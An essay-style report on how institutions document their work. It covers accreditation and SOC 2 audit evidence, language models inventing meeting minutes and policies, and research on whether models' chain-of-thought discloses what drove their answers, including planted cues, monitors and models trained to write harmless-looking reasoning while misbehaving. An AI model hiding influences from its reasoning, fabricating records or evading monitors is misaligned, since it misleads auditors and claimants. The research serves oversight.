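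The choice of accreditor also seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals accredited by The Joint Commission with those accredited by DNV on 24 measures. Only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, and chance alone would produce about one such difference in 24 tests.

Pellegrini (2019) responded to Lam's study by pointing to 170 published analyses of accreditation or certification, of which 135 were favourable and four negative. He argued that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. That is reasonable, but Lam and colleagues note that much of the earlier research measured the structures and processes that accreditors inspect. A hospital that prepares for an inspection should do well on those measures, even if its patients do not benefit. Counting favourable results also gives a weak study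 the same weight as a strong one.

Studies of patients' health are fewer, and their results are more mixed. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 such studies, of which 15 reported a positive effect and five did not. The review's favourable evidence on mortality came from two accreditation schemes, one American and one Danish.

Whether a study finds that accreditation improves care can depend on its design. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths within 30 days of a heart attack or stroke fell after South Korean hospitals gained accreditation. But it compared the same hospitals before and after, so improvements in treatment over those years could explain some of the fall. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*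 used a comparison group to allow for such trends, and found no significant improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. Deaths in hospital may have risen, though the researchers could not explain why.

Between 2008 and 2012, The Joint Commission made unannounced inspections of 1,984 American hospitals. Of the Medicare patients admitted during the weeks of these inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before and after. After adjustment, this was about one fewer death per 800 admissions. The difference was larger in major teaching hospitals, where the rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. The patients were similar in both periods, and the rate rose again after the inspectors left.

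The effect is small, and measures such as infections did not change significantly, so it is unclear what staff did differently. Still, the effect suggests that hospitals work differently when they are being watched, which fits Meyer and Rowan's account. It also suggests that the extra care helps patients, whether staff were following the accreditor's standards or were more alert.

### Minutes of a meeting that nobody held

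Suppose the biology department never discussed its students' statistics. To hide this without AI, someone would have to invent the minutes, the test results and the follow-up, and make them all agree. Given the accreditor's criteria, a language model could write several years of consistent minutes in an afternoon, along with a self-study chapter that cites them. As with clinical notes, the detail would no longer be evidence that anyone had done the work.

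This probably happens more often without any intent to deceive the accreditor. The head of department gives a model a true but brief note, "discussed assessment in March", and asks for minutes that meet the criterion. The model adds a discussion of weak statistics results and a decision to hold a workshop. The head is busy and accepts the draft, so the minutes record a decision that the department never made.

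The same risk applies to a hospital's policies. A hospital could generate a detailed procedure for preventing falls that covers every requirement in the standard, and never tell its nurses about it. The policy might be excellent, and an inspector who read it would find nothing missing.

Writing the self-study was also supposed to help the university, much as drafting reasons is supposed to discipline an official. The process takes years. Under MSCHE's *Standards for Accreditation and Requirements of Affiliation*, universities that join this American accreditor's preparatory programme in autumn 2026 will receive their visitors in 2029-30 or later. A lecturer who has to explain in the self-study how the department uses its test results may discover that it doesn't use them, but may never find out if a model writes the chapter from old files.

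However, if staff would have treated the self-study as a formality anyway, automating it simply saves them time. A small college with no quality office could spend those hours on teaching.

Peer reviewers may also use AI to read a long self-study. A reviewer could ask a model to find the evidence for each criterion, but if the university had used a model to write a passage for each one, the search would succeed every time. Looking for contradictions, such as minutes listing a lecturer who had already left, would be more useful. But the university could run the same search first and correct the mistakes.

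Power's argument helps to explain why accreditors are so vulnerable to generated documents. The evidence that a system of control exists is mostly text, whereas a student's understanding of statistics or a patient's recovery is not. An accreditor that examines the work itself is therefore less vulnerable.

### The allegations against Delve

A dispute over prewritten documents also arose in the certification of software companies in 2026. Companies that hold other firms' data often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines how they protect that data. Business customers may insist on seeing the report before signing a contract.

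Delve is a start-up that sells software to help companies through this process. Anonymous former customers, calling themselves DeepDelver, accused it of fabricating audit reports for hundreds of clients. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, they relied on a leaked spreadsheet and alleged that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical apart from the company's name and logo, with the same grammatical errors. They also alleged that draft reports contained test procedures and conclusions written before the accounting firm had tested anything.

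Delve replied that its document templates were only starting points, according to a summary of TechCrunch's April 2026 reporting in Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news digest. Delve also removed audit firms it considered substandard from its network and offered customers free repeat audits and security tests. Karun Kaushik, who runs Delve, said it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, which is not an admission of fabrication.

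Accountants had already complained about the wider market. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, an experienced examiner said some firms' reports were the same text with a different client's logo. Software vendors promised results within weeks or even hours, and some referred clients to accounting firms, which could then feel pressure to work at that speed. The vendors answer that their tools make the reports more accessible and efficient. They have a point, because the software can collect evidence directly from a client's systems, which gives the client less opportunity to edit it than a folder of screenshots would.

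In May 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued an alert warning peer reviewers, who inspect other accounting firms' work, that one SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal problems in a firm's work (Journal of Accountancy, *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*). If a firm finishes its work implausibly fast, for example, reviewers may compare about five engagements led by different partners. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests would indicate that the firm had not met the professional standards' requirement to adapt its work to each client.

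This comparison should catch the copying that DeepDelver alleged. It would be much less effective against a firm that had a language model reword every report and vary the sample sizes. Reviewers would then need evidence of the testing itself. If, according to a report, the auditor checked whether 25 departed employees' passwords still worked, a reviewer could ask for the 25 names and repeat a few of the checks in the system's logs.

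### Accreditors' rules on AI

The New England Commission of Higher Education (NECHE), which accredits universities, has proposed rules on AI use for both sides of the process. Its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Accreditation Process* allows a university to use AI for its self-study, but expects it to describe that use in the report's introduction. Britain's audit regulator, by contrast, lets audit teams leave some AI drafting out of their files.

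The disclosure would help peer reviewers decide which parts to question more closely, but they could not use it to check whether the biology department held its meeting. It also covers reports prepared for NECHE, not necessarily the minutes and policies behind them. Once nearly every university discloses some use of AI, reviewers will no longer be able to use a general statement to distinguish careful universities from careless ones.

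To protect confidential material, NECHE would let peer reviewers use only AI systems it has licensed. Reviewers could use AI to support their analysis and judgement, but not as a substitute for it. This rule, like the Home Office's rule for asylum caseworkers, is hard to enforce, and the proposed guidelines do not require reviewers to record how they used the tool.

### Checks that do not depend on submitted text

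During a visit, peer reviewers can ask the biology lecturers separately what they decided about statistics and why, and ask students whether the workshop took place. This will expose invented minutes unless several people tell the same false story. The university can rehearse its staff, so the reviewers should choose some of the people they meet.

Student work is less reliable evidence than it used to be, because students can generate it with AI too. eCampus News' *Accreditation's AI reckoning* (2026) cites an OECD report's distinction between better performance and real learning, and argues that accreditors should ask whether a university can show that its students can explain their decisions. The biology department could test the skill the workshop was meant to teach by having a sample of students analyse an unfamiliar set of data under supervision.

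Hospital outcome data are harder to fake, since a hospital cannot change whether a patient died. But a fair comparison has to account for how ill the patients were, which is judged from diagnoses the hospital recorded. If an AI scribe adds more diagnoses, the patients look sicker, and the same number of deaths looks like a better result. Accreditors who use adjusted death rates should therefore also check a few of the diagnoses.

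An unannounced visit gives an institution less time to prepare, but surprise alone may not reveal much more. In *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. The two groups did not differ in how well they met the performance indicators, though a trial of 23 hospitals could miss a moderate difference. Another possible explanation is that staff behave better once inspectors arrive, whether or not the visit was announced, as the American death rates suggest.

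A hospital that is missing a policy can use AI to write one overnight, so it may be able to fill the gap during an inspection that lasts several days. This gives inspectors another reason to collect the records on the first morning. They can then ask nurses on the ward to describe what they do before showing them the policy.

Accreditors' work also needs checking. State agencies have re-inspected some American hospitals after an accreditor's visit, and the "disparity rate" measures how often they found serious problems that the accreditor had not reported. NCHR, a non-profit health research group, cites federal data showing a rate of 46% for hospitals and 57% for psychiatric hospitals. Some of those problems may have developed between the two visits.

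In June 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued a rule that will change this arrangement when it takes effect on 16 June 2027. According to the American Hospital Association, CMS will phase out the repeat inspections to reduce the burden on hospitals, and state inspectors will accompany accreditors instead. Accreditors must also stop announcing their Medicare inspections. Slater (2026), in *CMS Finalizes Accrediting Organization Standards*, notes that CMS had found cases of advance notice and was concerned about accreditors selling consulting services. An accreditor that performs unacceptably will have to publish a correction plan, due within ten business days according to Credentialing Resource Center's *CMS issues final rule to enhance AO oversight*.

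On joint visits, the state's and the accreditor's inspectors see the same hospital on the same day, so the accreditor can no longer explain a missed problem by saying it developed later. But the accreditor's inspectors will probably be unusually careful with a state official beside them, just as hospital staff seem to be when inspectors are present. CMS will also lose an independent second look at the hospital. It could keep some of that benefit by sending state inspectors back, without notice, to a small random sample of hospitals that passed.

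## Experiments on whether models report what drove their answers

Researchers test whether a model's chain-of-thought faithfully describes what caused its answer by running the model again on the same case with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a person. Simply questioning the model is less useful than questioning a person, because its reply is only more generated text.

### Planting a cue

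The most common test adds a cue that should not affect the answer. Suppose an agency has a model decide 100 disability benefit claims and saves the reasoning and the outcomes. It then runs the same claims with one line added to each file: "Team leader expects a refusal." The line contains no information about the claimant's health, but 30 awards become refusals.

The agency reads the reasoning for those 30 claims. In nine, the reasoning mentions the team leader's expectation as a factor. In the other 21, it discusses walking distances and doctors' letters and concludes that the claimant has too few points. The disclosure rate is therefore 30%.

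The explanations in those 21 files are misleading, because the model would have made an award without the added line. If the reasoning for the 70 unchanged claims doesn't mention the line either, all 91 files contain ordinary-looking reasoning, and an auditor can't tell from reading it which 21 are misleading. In a borderline case, the reasoning might even cite real evidence and apply the rules correctly.

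A careful tester also runs the original files twice, because a few outcomes would change by chance even without the cue. The test also doesn't rule out an effect on the 70 unchanged claims, since the cue may have reinforced a refusal that the model was going to make anyway.

### Results from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, the models then often chose B for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning and instead argued for whichever option they had picked.

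Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on newer models trained to reason at length. They put an answer into the prompt and counted how often the reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. But in a study by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had not had the same reasoning training. A disclosure rate is therefore specific to the model and cues tested, and an agency could not assume it would get the same rate with its own files.

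*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model gave the same answer without the remaining sentences, they took those sentences to be post hoc, written after the conclusion was fixed. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and then fell.

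*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) suggests a more benign explanation for the fall. A large model may already have the knowledge it needs, so it reaches the same answer with or without the written steps. Lanham and colleagues themselves warned that post hoc reasoning can still be faithful. A model that already knows the answer could write down the considerations that support it.

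Experiments with planted cues don't show whether models behave this way in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without cues, using 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the salt flat is south of the river. It correctly answered "No" to the river question in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning from the hemispheres the two places are in. It wrongly answered "No" to the salt flat question in 126 of 200 runs. In the published example of this wrong answer, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

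Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was right much more often on one version than the other, and its errors matched a general lean towards "Yes" or "No" on questions of that type. By this measure, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These are percentages of all question pairs, so they can't be compared directly with the 25% and 39% disclosure rates, which cover only cases in which a cue changed the answer.

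The researchers acknowledge that a different word order might lead the model to focus on different facts. But they could partly detect the lean in the model's internal calculations before it had written any reasoning. An agency could easily use the same method by asking its model whether a claimant qualifies and, separately, whether the claimant fails to qualify.

Asking a model afterwards how it reached an answer can be misleading too. Barez and colleagues describe research by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a memorised table for numbers of about that size. When asked about its method, it described the schoolbook one of adding the digits and carrying the one.

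### Cues inside the case file

In most of these tests, the cue was in the user's own message. An agency's system would more often find it in letters, emails and case notes retrieved through other software. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether the cue's location makes a difference, using 15 models that anyone can download.

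One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also received information suggesting that a person was liberal or conservative. This information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or a browsing history, from which the model had to infer the person's views. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is a model's request for data from other software.

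The researchers then checked whether the answer took the person's side and whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to that person. This test is stricter than looking for a mention of the cue, because the reasoning can include someone's politics without any acknowledgment that they affected the answer.

All 15 models disclosed the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. They also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw documents. To measure how many answers followed the cue without saying so, Gema and colleagues used

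unreported influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − disclosure rate)

For the benefit claims, this gives 0.30 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.21, the 21 misleading files out of 100. In the study, tool results had a higher rate of unreported influence on every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points. This is a concern for case files, which consist largely of raw documents that a system would fetch with tools.

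Instructions did not reliably narrow the gap between the two locations. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute all relevant information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer, the gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because unreported influence from the user's message rose. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points.

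The researchers also used another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers in the transcripts. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73, where random guessing gets 0.5. Giving it the chain-of-thought as well as the request and the answer raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool. Adding the chain-of-thought slightly improved the score of a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, in both cases.

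The comparisons in this study are more reliable than the exact rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each passage disclosed the tailoring. A second judge found more disclosure for every model but confirmed the main results. Tailoring an answer to someone's politics may be harmless in a casual conversation, but a team leader's wishes should never decide a benefit claim.

### Mistakes planted in the reasoning

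If an answer depends on the written steps, a mistake in the steps should carry through to the answer. Saffarini tested this in *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The study planted four types of error in the reasoning of eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 30 problems. Each model had to give one answer that followed the corrupted reasoning and another worked out from scratch.

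The overall faithfulness score was 56.1%. The newest large models scored 67% to 69%, the older ones 50% to 59% and the smallest 35% to 42%. The trend is encouraging, but the test explicitly asked for an answer based on the corrupted steps, so part of the score may reflect how well a model follows that instruction. The score is weaker evidence of how much a model relies on its reasoning without that instruction.

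Saffarini also asked the models whether a corrupted text contained an error. They found it 4.1% of the time with a hint and 1.5% without one. An agency using one of these models to check the reasoning in its files would have missed nearly all of these planted mistakes. But when the reasoning followed a fixed template of numbered steps, apparent detection rose above 95%, because the task had become text matching.

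### Reasoning written after the answer has settled

A long chain-of-thought may contain both reasoning that produces the answer and later text that doesn't. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where the first ends and the second begins. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence. They used three models and four sets of problems in mathematics, logic and science, and kept only cases where reasoning had made a substantial difference.

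Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. On average, the jump came nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end. Gemma 4's answer often settled after 13% to 23% of the text, and gpt-oss-20b's after 43% to 68%. The remaining text often included phrases that suggested doubt or rechecking, but the answer hardly ever changed.

To confirm this, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after the settling point, and in 61% when they changed 20% of those before it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because when they altered the earlier numbers they also deleted the later text, which might have corrected the damage. The later text also had some influence, since the answer stayed the same in only 72% of runs when they changed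 half its numbers.

So in a benefit file, a sentence such as "However, the doctor's letter should be considered again" is poor evidence of reconsideration. The refusal may already have been settled several paragraphs earlier, though a human reviewer would naturally read the sentence as a sign of care.

### A tenth of the steps in medical answers

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps with its answer, and supported each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. If the answer changed, they counted the step as causal.

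Only about 10% of the steps passed, but the other 90% may still have contributed to the answers. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a patient's fever, cough and chest X-ray would probably make the same diagnosis without the cough, so the cough would fail this test even though the doctor relied on it. The researchers accept that removing one step at a time misses such combinations and gives only a lower bound on how many steps mattered. Their method also removes a fact from the question rather than a step from the reasoning, so it tests whether the model needed that fact.

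The same study also planted hints, and this test gave clearer results. When the prompt named a wrong option as correct, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The study detected mentions with a program that recognised set phrases, so it may have missed subtle ones. A model might also reasonably treat "The correct answer is option B" as an instruction, but a reader of its explanation would still want to know that it had done so.

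*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) changed a clinically meaningful detail in medical questions and checked whether the chain-of-thought mentioned the new detail. Across a group of mostly small general and medical models, it did so in only 10.5% of cases. That figure may be too low, because the check searched for the new word and would miss a paraphrase. Even so, the result is worrying for any institution that relies on the reasoning to show that a model took a particular fact into account. Corrupting the reasoning also barely affected accuracy for most of the models.

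### What a missing mention proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many of these studies mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model performs a huge number of calculations at once and then produces a short text that has to leave most of them out, so the text may describe part of the process accurately and still omit the cue.

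The researchers first repeated the usual test on three small models, with cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". At least 80% of the explanations did not mention the cue. The researchers then ran other tests on those explanations. When they replaced the whole chain-of-thought with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in some. So some explanations that omitted the cue did affect the answer.

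Zaman and Srivastava next asked each model for many explanations of the same case. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one explanation mentioned the professor approached 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. They take this as a sign that the model often has the information but leaves it out of a particular explanation. For subtler cues, such as an answer hidden in the prompt's formatting, extra attempts hardly raised the small models' chance of mentioning the cue.

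Their most informative experiment separates two routes by which a cue can affect an answer. Suppose the model gives a benefit claim a 20% probability of refusal. If the tester adds the team leader's line but keeps the original reasoning, the probability rises to 40%. If the tester leaves the line out but inserts the reasoning the model wrote when the line was present, it rises to 50%. In symbols,

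direct effect = p(cue, old reasoning) − p(no cue, old reasoning) = 40% − 20% = 20 points

indirect effect = p(no cue, new reasoning) − p(no cue, old reasoning) = 50% − 20% = 30 points

where p is the probability of refusal. An indirect effect of zero would mean that the new reasoning was mere decoration. For the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found effects above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

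This is a good argument against calling all such reasoning post hoc, but it is less reassuring for an auditor. In the benefit example, the team leader's wish affects the decision through the new reasoning without being mentioned there, perhaps because the reasoning gives more weight to the evidence against the claimant. The text is a cause of the refusal, yet it omits the reason the claimant would most want to know. It also helps little that one explanation in 16 mentions the cue, because an institution normally files only one.

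Zaman and Srivastava also report a weakness in their measurements. The model that judged whether an explanation mentioned the cue missed about two-thirds of the mentions, and about two-thirds of the mentions it reported were false. They repeated two of the tests using only explanations that contained none of the cue's words and reached the same conclusions. They claim only that an explanation that omits a cue is not necessarily unfaithful, and their evidence supports that.

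### Tasks that need the reasoning

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) provides stronger evidence in favour of written reasoning. The study replaced a model's internal representation of a written step with one for a different fact. If the model uses the step, its answer should change to the one the new fact implies. For Qwen3-4B, a small model, this happened in 78.3% of 851 attempts, compared with about 10% for replacements at random positions.

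This is a demanding test because the answer has to change in a predicted way. In the same study, simply editing the text gave a score about 11 points higher, so tests based on edited text may overstate how much a model uses its reasoning. But the questions involved chains of facts with a definite answer at each step, unlike a decision that requires weighing two doctors' conflicting opinions.

Many researchers expect a model's written reasoning to be most informative when the model cannot solve the problem without it. A person can multiply 3 by 4 in their head and then write any explanation they like, but to multiply two six-digit numbers on paper, they need the intermediate results. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, argues on similar grounds that monitoring works best against harms that require complex reasoning. It cites Emmons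 and colleagues, who found that models struggle to evade monitors when the task requires a chain of thought.

Results are mixed, however, on how question difficulty affects a model's reliance on its reasoning. In the experiment with replaced steps, Qwen3-4B relied on its reasoning about equally for easy and hard questions, while an even smaller model relied on it less as questions got harder. Scalena and colleagues found that the amount of text a model wrote after its answer had settled depended more on the model than on the task.

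The argument also offers little reassurance about routine administration. A capable model may need hardly any written reasoning to decide a straightforward benefit claim or match an invoice with a delivery note, so its written reasoning may be least informative for these decisions. Institutions have the most to gain from automating them because there are so many.

### Training models to disclose

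Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, try to train models to give more faithful reasoning. A model answers a question twice, once with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and once without it. A second model reads the reasoning from the answer with the cue and predicts the answer without it. If the first model writes in its reasoning that the professor's opinion was decisive, the second can predict that the answer will change. The training rewards reasoning that leads to correct predictions. When the reasoning leads to a wrong prediction, the first model rewrites it to mention the cue and learns from the new version.

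The method also penalises reporting influences that did not affect the answer. Hase and Potts score a monitor by the geometric mean of two rates: the share of real influences it detects and the share of unaffected answers it correctly leaves unflagged. In the benefit example, a monitor that caught 30% of the influences and raised no false alarms would score √(0.3 × 1), or about 55%, while one that flagged every file would score zero.

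Training raised the score by 35 points. But when the simulator predicted answers to more general variations of a question, such as "least" instead of "most", its accuracy rose by only two points. The improvement also did not carry over to cues against an answer. A model could therefore learn to report "Team leader expects a refusal" and still omit "Team leader doubts that an award is justified". Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before training, but they improved more with it.

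A trained model may still follow the cue. An agency would then know about more of its 30 bad refusals but would still have to correct them. Zaman and Srivastava worry that such training teaches models to mention artificial hints instead of the influences that matter in practice, and the two-point gain supports that concern.

Training the reasoning at all also carries a risk. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Baker and colleagues that rewarded models for reasoning that satisfied a monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave. Partly for this reason, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to avoid training the chain-of-thought to "look nice". Hase and Potts reward accurate predictions of the model's behaviour. This is a better target than reasoning that looks nice, but their method still depends on which behaviour the trainer thinks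 to test.

### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues set four conditions for treating a chain-of-thought as a faithful explanation. The chain-of-thought behind a decision to refuse someone a benefit could fail each of them.

| Condition | Requirement | A refusal that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a written step can change the conclusion | The reasoning cites the claimant's medication, but the model would have refused whatever the medication was |
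| Causal dependence | The conclusion results from the written reasoning | The team leader's line settled the outcome, and the model wrote reasons to fit |
| Completeness | The reasoning discloses every critical cause | Walking distance and the team leader's line both mattered, but only the distance appears |
| Soundness | The reasoning meets the proper standards, such as logic or law | The reasoning demands twelve points for the standard rate, which needs eight |

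A complete explanation has to include the causes that mattered, but not every calculation. A cue that reverses a decision matters enough to belong in even a short explanation, which partly answers Zaman and Srivastava.

Soundness fits less well. Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary but concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately. An accurate report of bad reasoning would be very useful to an auditor. If the model really did require twelve points, the auditor would want the file to show it.

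One study measured how often researchers rely on chain-of-thought as an explanation, using GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on the technique from April 2024 to June 2025. In 217 of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The share was 14 out of 35 in medicine and 3 out of 13 in law and finance. The samples in these fields are small, and the count covers research papers, not the systems that hospitals and courts use. Still, many researchers relied on an assumption that earlier experiments had already called into question.

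One objection is that people's explanations are often unfaithful too. Barez and colleagues answer that people in important positions can face cross-examination and comparison with other evidence, while readers often accept a chain-of-thought without either check. They accept that a chain-of-thought can help people communicate with a model and monitor it, but ask that anyone who presents it as an explanation also report how they tested it.

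### Which text an institution could file

An agency that wants to keep a model's reasoning may not be able to get it, because some vendors withhold the raw chain-of-thought. The agency may then have only a summary of it or the explanation in the final reply. Summarizing is another stage at which a cue can be lost. Even if the model wrote in its raw reasoning that the team leader's line had decided the outcome, the summary might mention only that the model had reviewed the mobility evidence.

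The experiments apply to different documents. Gema and colleagues studied raw reasoning, which they could read because they used downloadable models. Afolabi and colleagues studied the steps that commercial models listed in their replies, which are closer to what most institutions could file. A high disclosure rate in the raw reasoning would not guarantee a high rate in the reply.

The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that developers publish raw reasoning. It argues that public scrutiny would pressure developers to make the text presentable, and so less useful for detecting misbehaviour. That concern is reasonable, but it applies less to an auditor who reads the text in confidence. Many developers also have their own reason to leave the reasoning untouched, because they rely on it to monitor their models. Even so, recent system cards, the reports that developers publish about new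 models, describe models sometimes reasoning in ways that monitors miss.

An institution that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can save everything the model writes and rerun a disputed case years later, but it may have to accept a less capable model.

### From exam questions to case files

Most of these experiments used questions with a few fixed answers so that researchers could immediately see whether an answer had changed. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) found only one clinical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that tested whether reasoning steps caused the answer. It found no equivalent for free-text answers based on a patient's records over time, which is what a hospital would need.

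Some institutional decisions resemble exam questions. A PIP assessor, for example, chooses one of several levels of ability for each activity, so a tester could plant a cue and see whether the chosen level changes. An asylum decision ends in a grant or a refusal, but it rests on judgements about credibility that have no known correct answer. A clinical note or an accreditation report may have no single answer to compare, so the tester would have to decide which differences in wording mattered.

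These percentages can't be assumed to apply to other systems, because they vary with the model, the cue and the cue's position in the prompt, and several of the models tested are already old. A hospital cannot conclude that 10% of its system's reasons are genuine, and an agency cannot conclude that its model will disclose a quarter of improper influences. Gema and colleagues' finding about location is more likely to apply to other systems, since it held for all 15 models, though they tested opinions on contested questions rather than the facts of a claim.

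The method is the part of these experiments that an agency could most easily apply. It could take several hundred closed claims, remove the outcomes and run them through its system with and without the team leader's line. It could also change the claimant's nationality, reorder the documents or add a leading question from the official. It would have to use the same model version and instructions as in its real decisions, and repeat the test whenever either changed.

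Such a test would also catch influences that the reasoning omits. In the example of the 100 claims, comparing the outcomes reveals all 30 changed decisions, while reading the reasoning reveals nine. But the comparison works only for influences that somebody thinks to test. If the model also marks down claimants for spelling mistakes in their letters, and nobody has varied the spelling, this may not show up in either the test or the written reasoning.

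## The dispute over whether generated text can count as reasons

A model's written reasoning can omit whatever drove its answer, as the experiments with planted cues showed. Scholars disagree about whether that matters once an official has read the text, agreed with it and signed it. Most write about American rulemaking, in which an agency issues general regulations after considering public comments, but their arguments also apply to individual decisions.

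Suppose local building rules require a new house to stand at least three metres from the neighbour's land. A model reads a permit application, notes a distance of two metres and drafts a refusal. It would also have drafted a refusal at four metres, because its training files included many refusals for people on the applicant's street. The official measures the distance on the plans, confirms that it is two metres and signs the refusal.

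### Pesch: an official can adopt the draft

Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, would accept this refusal. European Union and German law require authorities to give reasons so that the applicant can understand and challenge a decision and a court can review it. Pesch argues that an official who checks a draft adopts its reasons, even without changing a word. The applicant and the court can then assess the two metres without knowing how the model works, since its use explains only why the authority decided faster.

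Without meaningful human involvement, the same text would fail as a statement of reasons. It would look like an account of how the authority reached the decision, but would not show which factors counted or how much. Pesch adds that a model's stated reasons always differ from the real ones, which is too strong, since in some experiments the model's written steps did change its answer. But an authority that cannot tell which of its letters are accurate still cannot rely on them to show how it reached its decisions.

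This position fits ordinary practice, because officials have long signed letters that their staff drafted. Its weak point is the claim that a model's output is "fully verifiable". The official can verify the distance. But as with Nevada's draft rulings, checking every sentence will not reveal what the draft leaves out, such as an exemption for corner plots.

The problem is harder when the authority has discretion. Suppose it may waive the three-metre rule if the house would hardly affect the neighbour's light. A draft granting the waiver and a draft refusing it might both be lawful and well argued. Pesch notes that general-purpose models can produce conflicting decisions from the same file. An official who would have signed either draft has, in Pesch's sense, adopted the reasons in the one they signed, but the applicant's result depended on which draft the model happened to produce.

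### Pasquale: somebody has to have thought about it

Pasquale argues that in many cases a person must work out the reasons in response to the applicant's arguments. In Pasquale's view, a legal decision should reflect intellectual and emotional engagement with the case, including some understanding of what a refusal would do to the applicant. Pasquale exempts simple, low-stakes decisions, such as a ticket for a driver filmed passing a red light or an online fishing licence, if people can easily appeal to a human official.

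Pasquale gives two answers to the objection that judges already sign what their clerks write. First, a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has experienced, whereas a model only predicts the next piece of text. Second, some laws require the decision-maker to consider the material personally, as the Australian court held in *Tickner*, so a clerk's summary would not be enough either.

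The second answer is better because it does not depend on any theory of what models understand. How a model produces a sentence does not determine whether the sentence contains a good reason. But the second answer applies only where the law imposes such a duty.

Much existing administration would also fail Pasquale's standard. An official who decides forty applications in a day may not engage emotionally with any of them. Adam Samaha, a law professor whom Pasquale cites, defends some rubber-stamping as a way to get decisions of reasonable quality at a tolerable cost. Pasquale proposes appointing more ministers or letting others share the task when ministers are overloaded. That is expensive, and applicants would wait longer if nobody paid for it. Pasquale's argument is most persuasive for decisions about hardship or mercy, where understanding the person's situation is part of the job.

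### Ascher and Lewis: a minimum of human work

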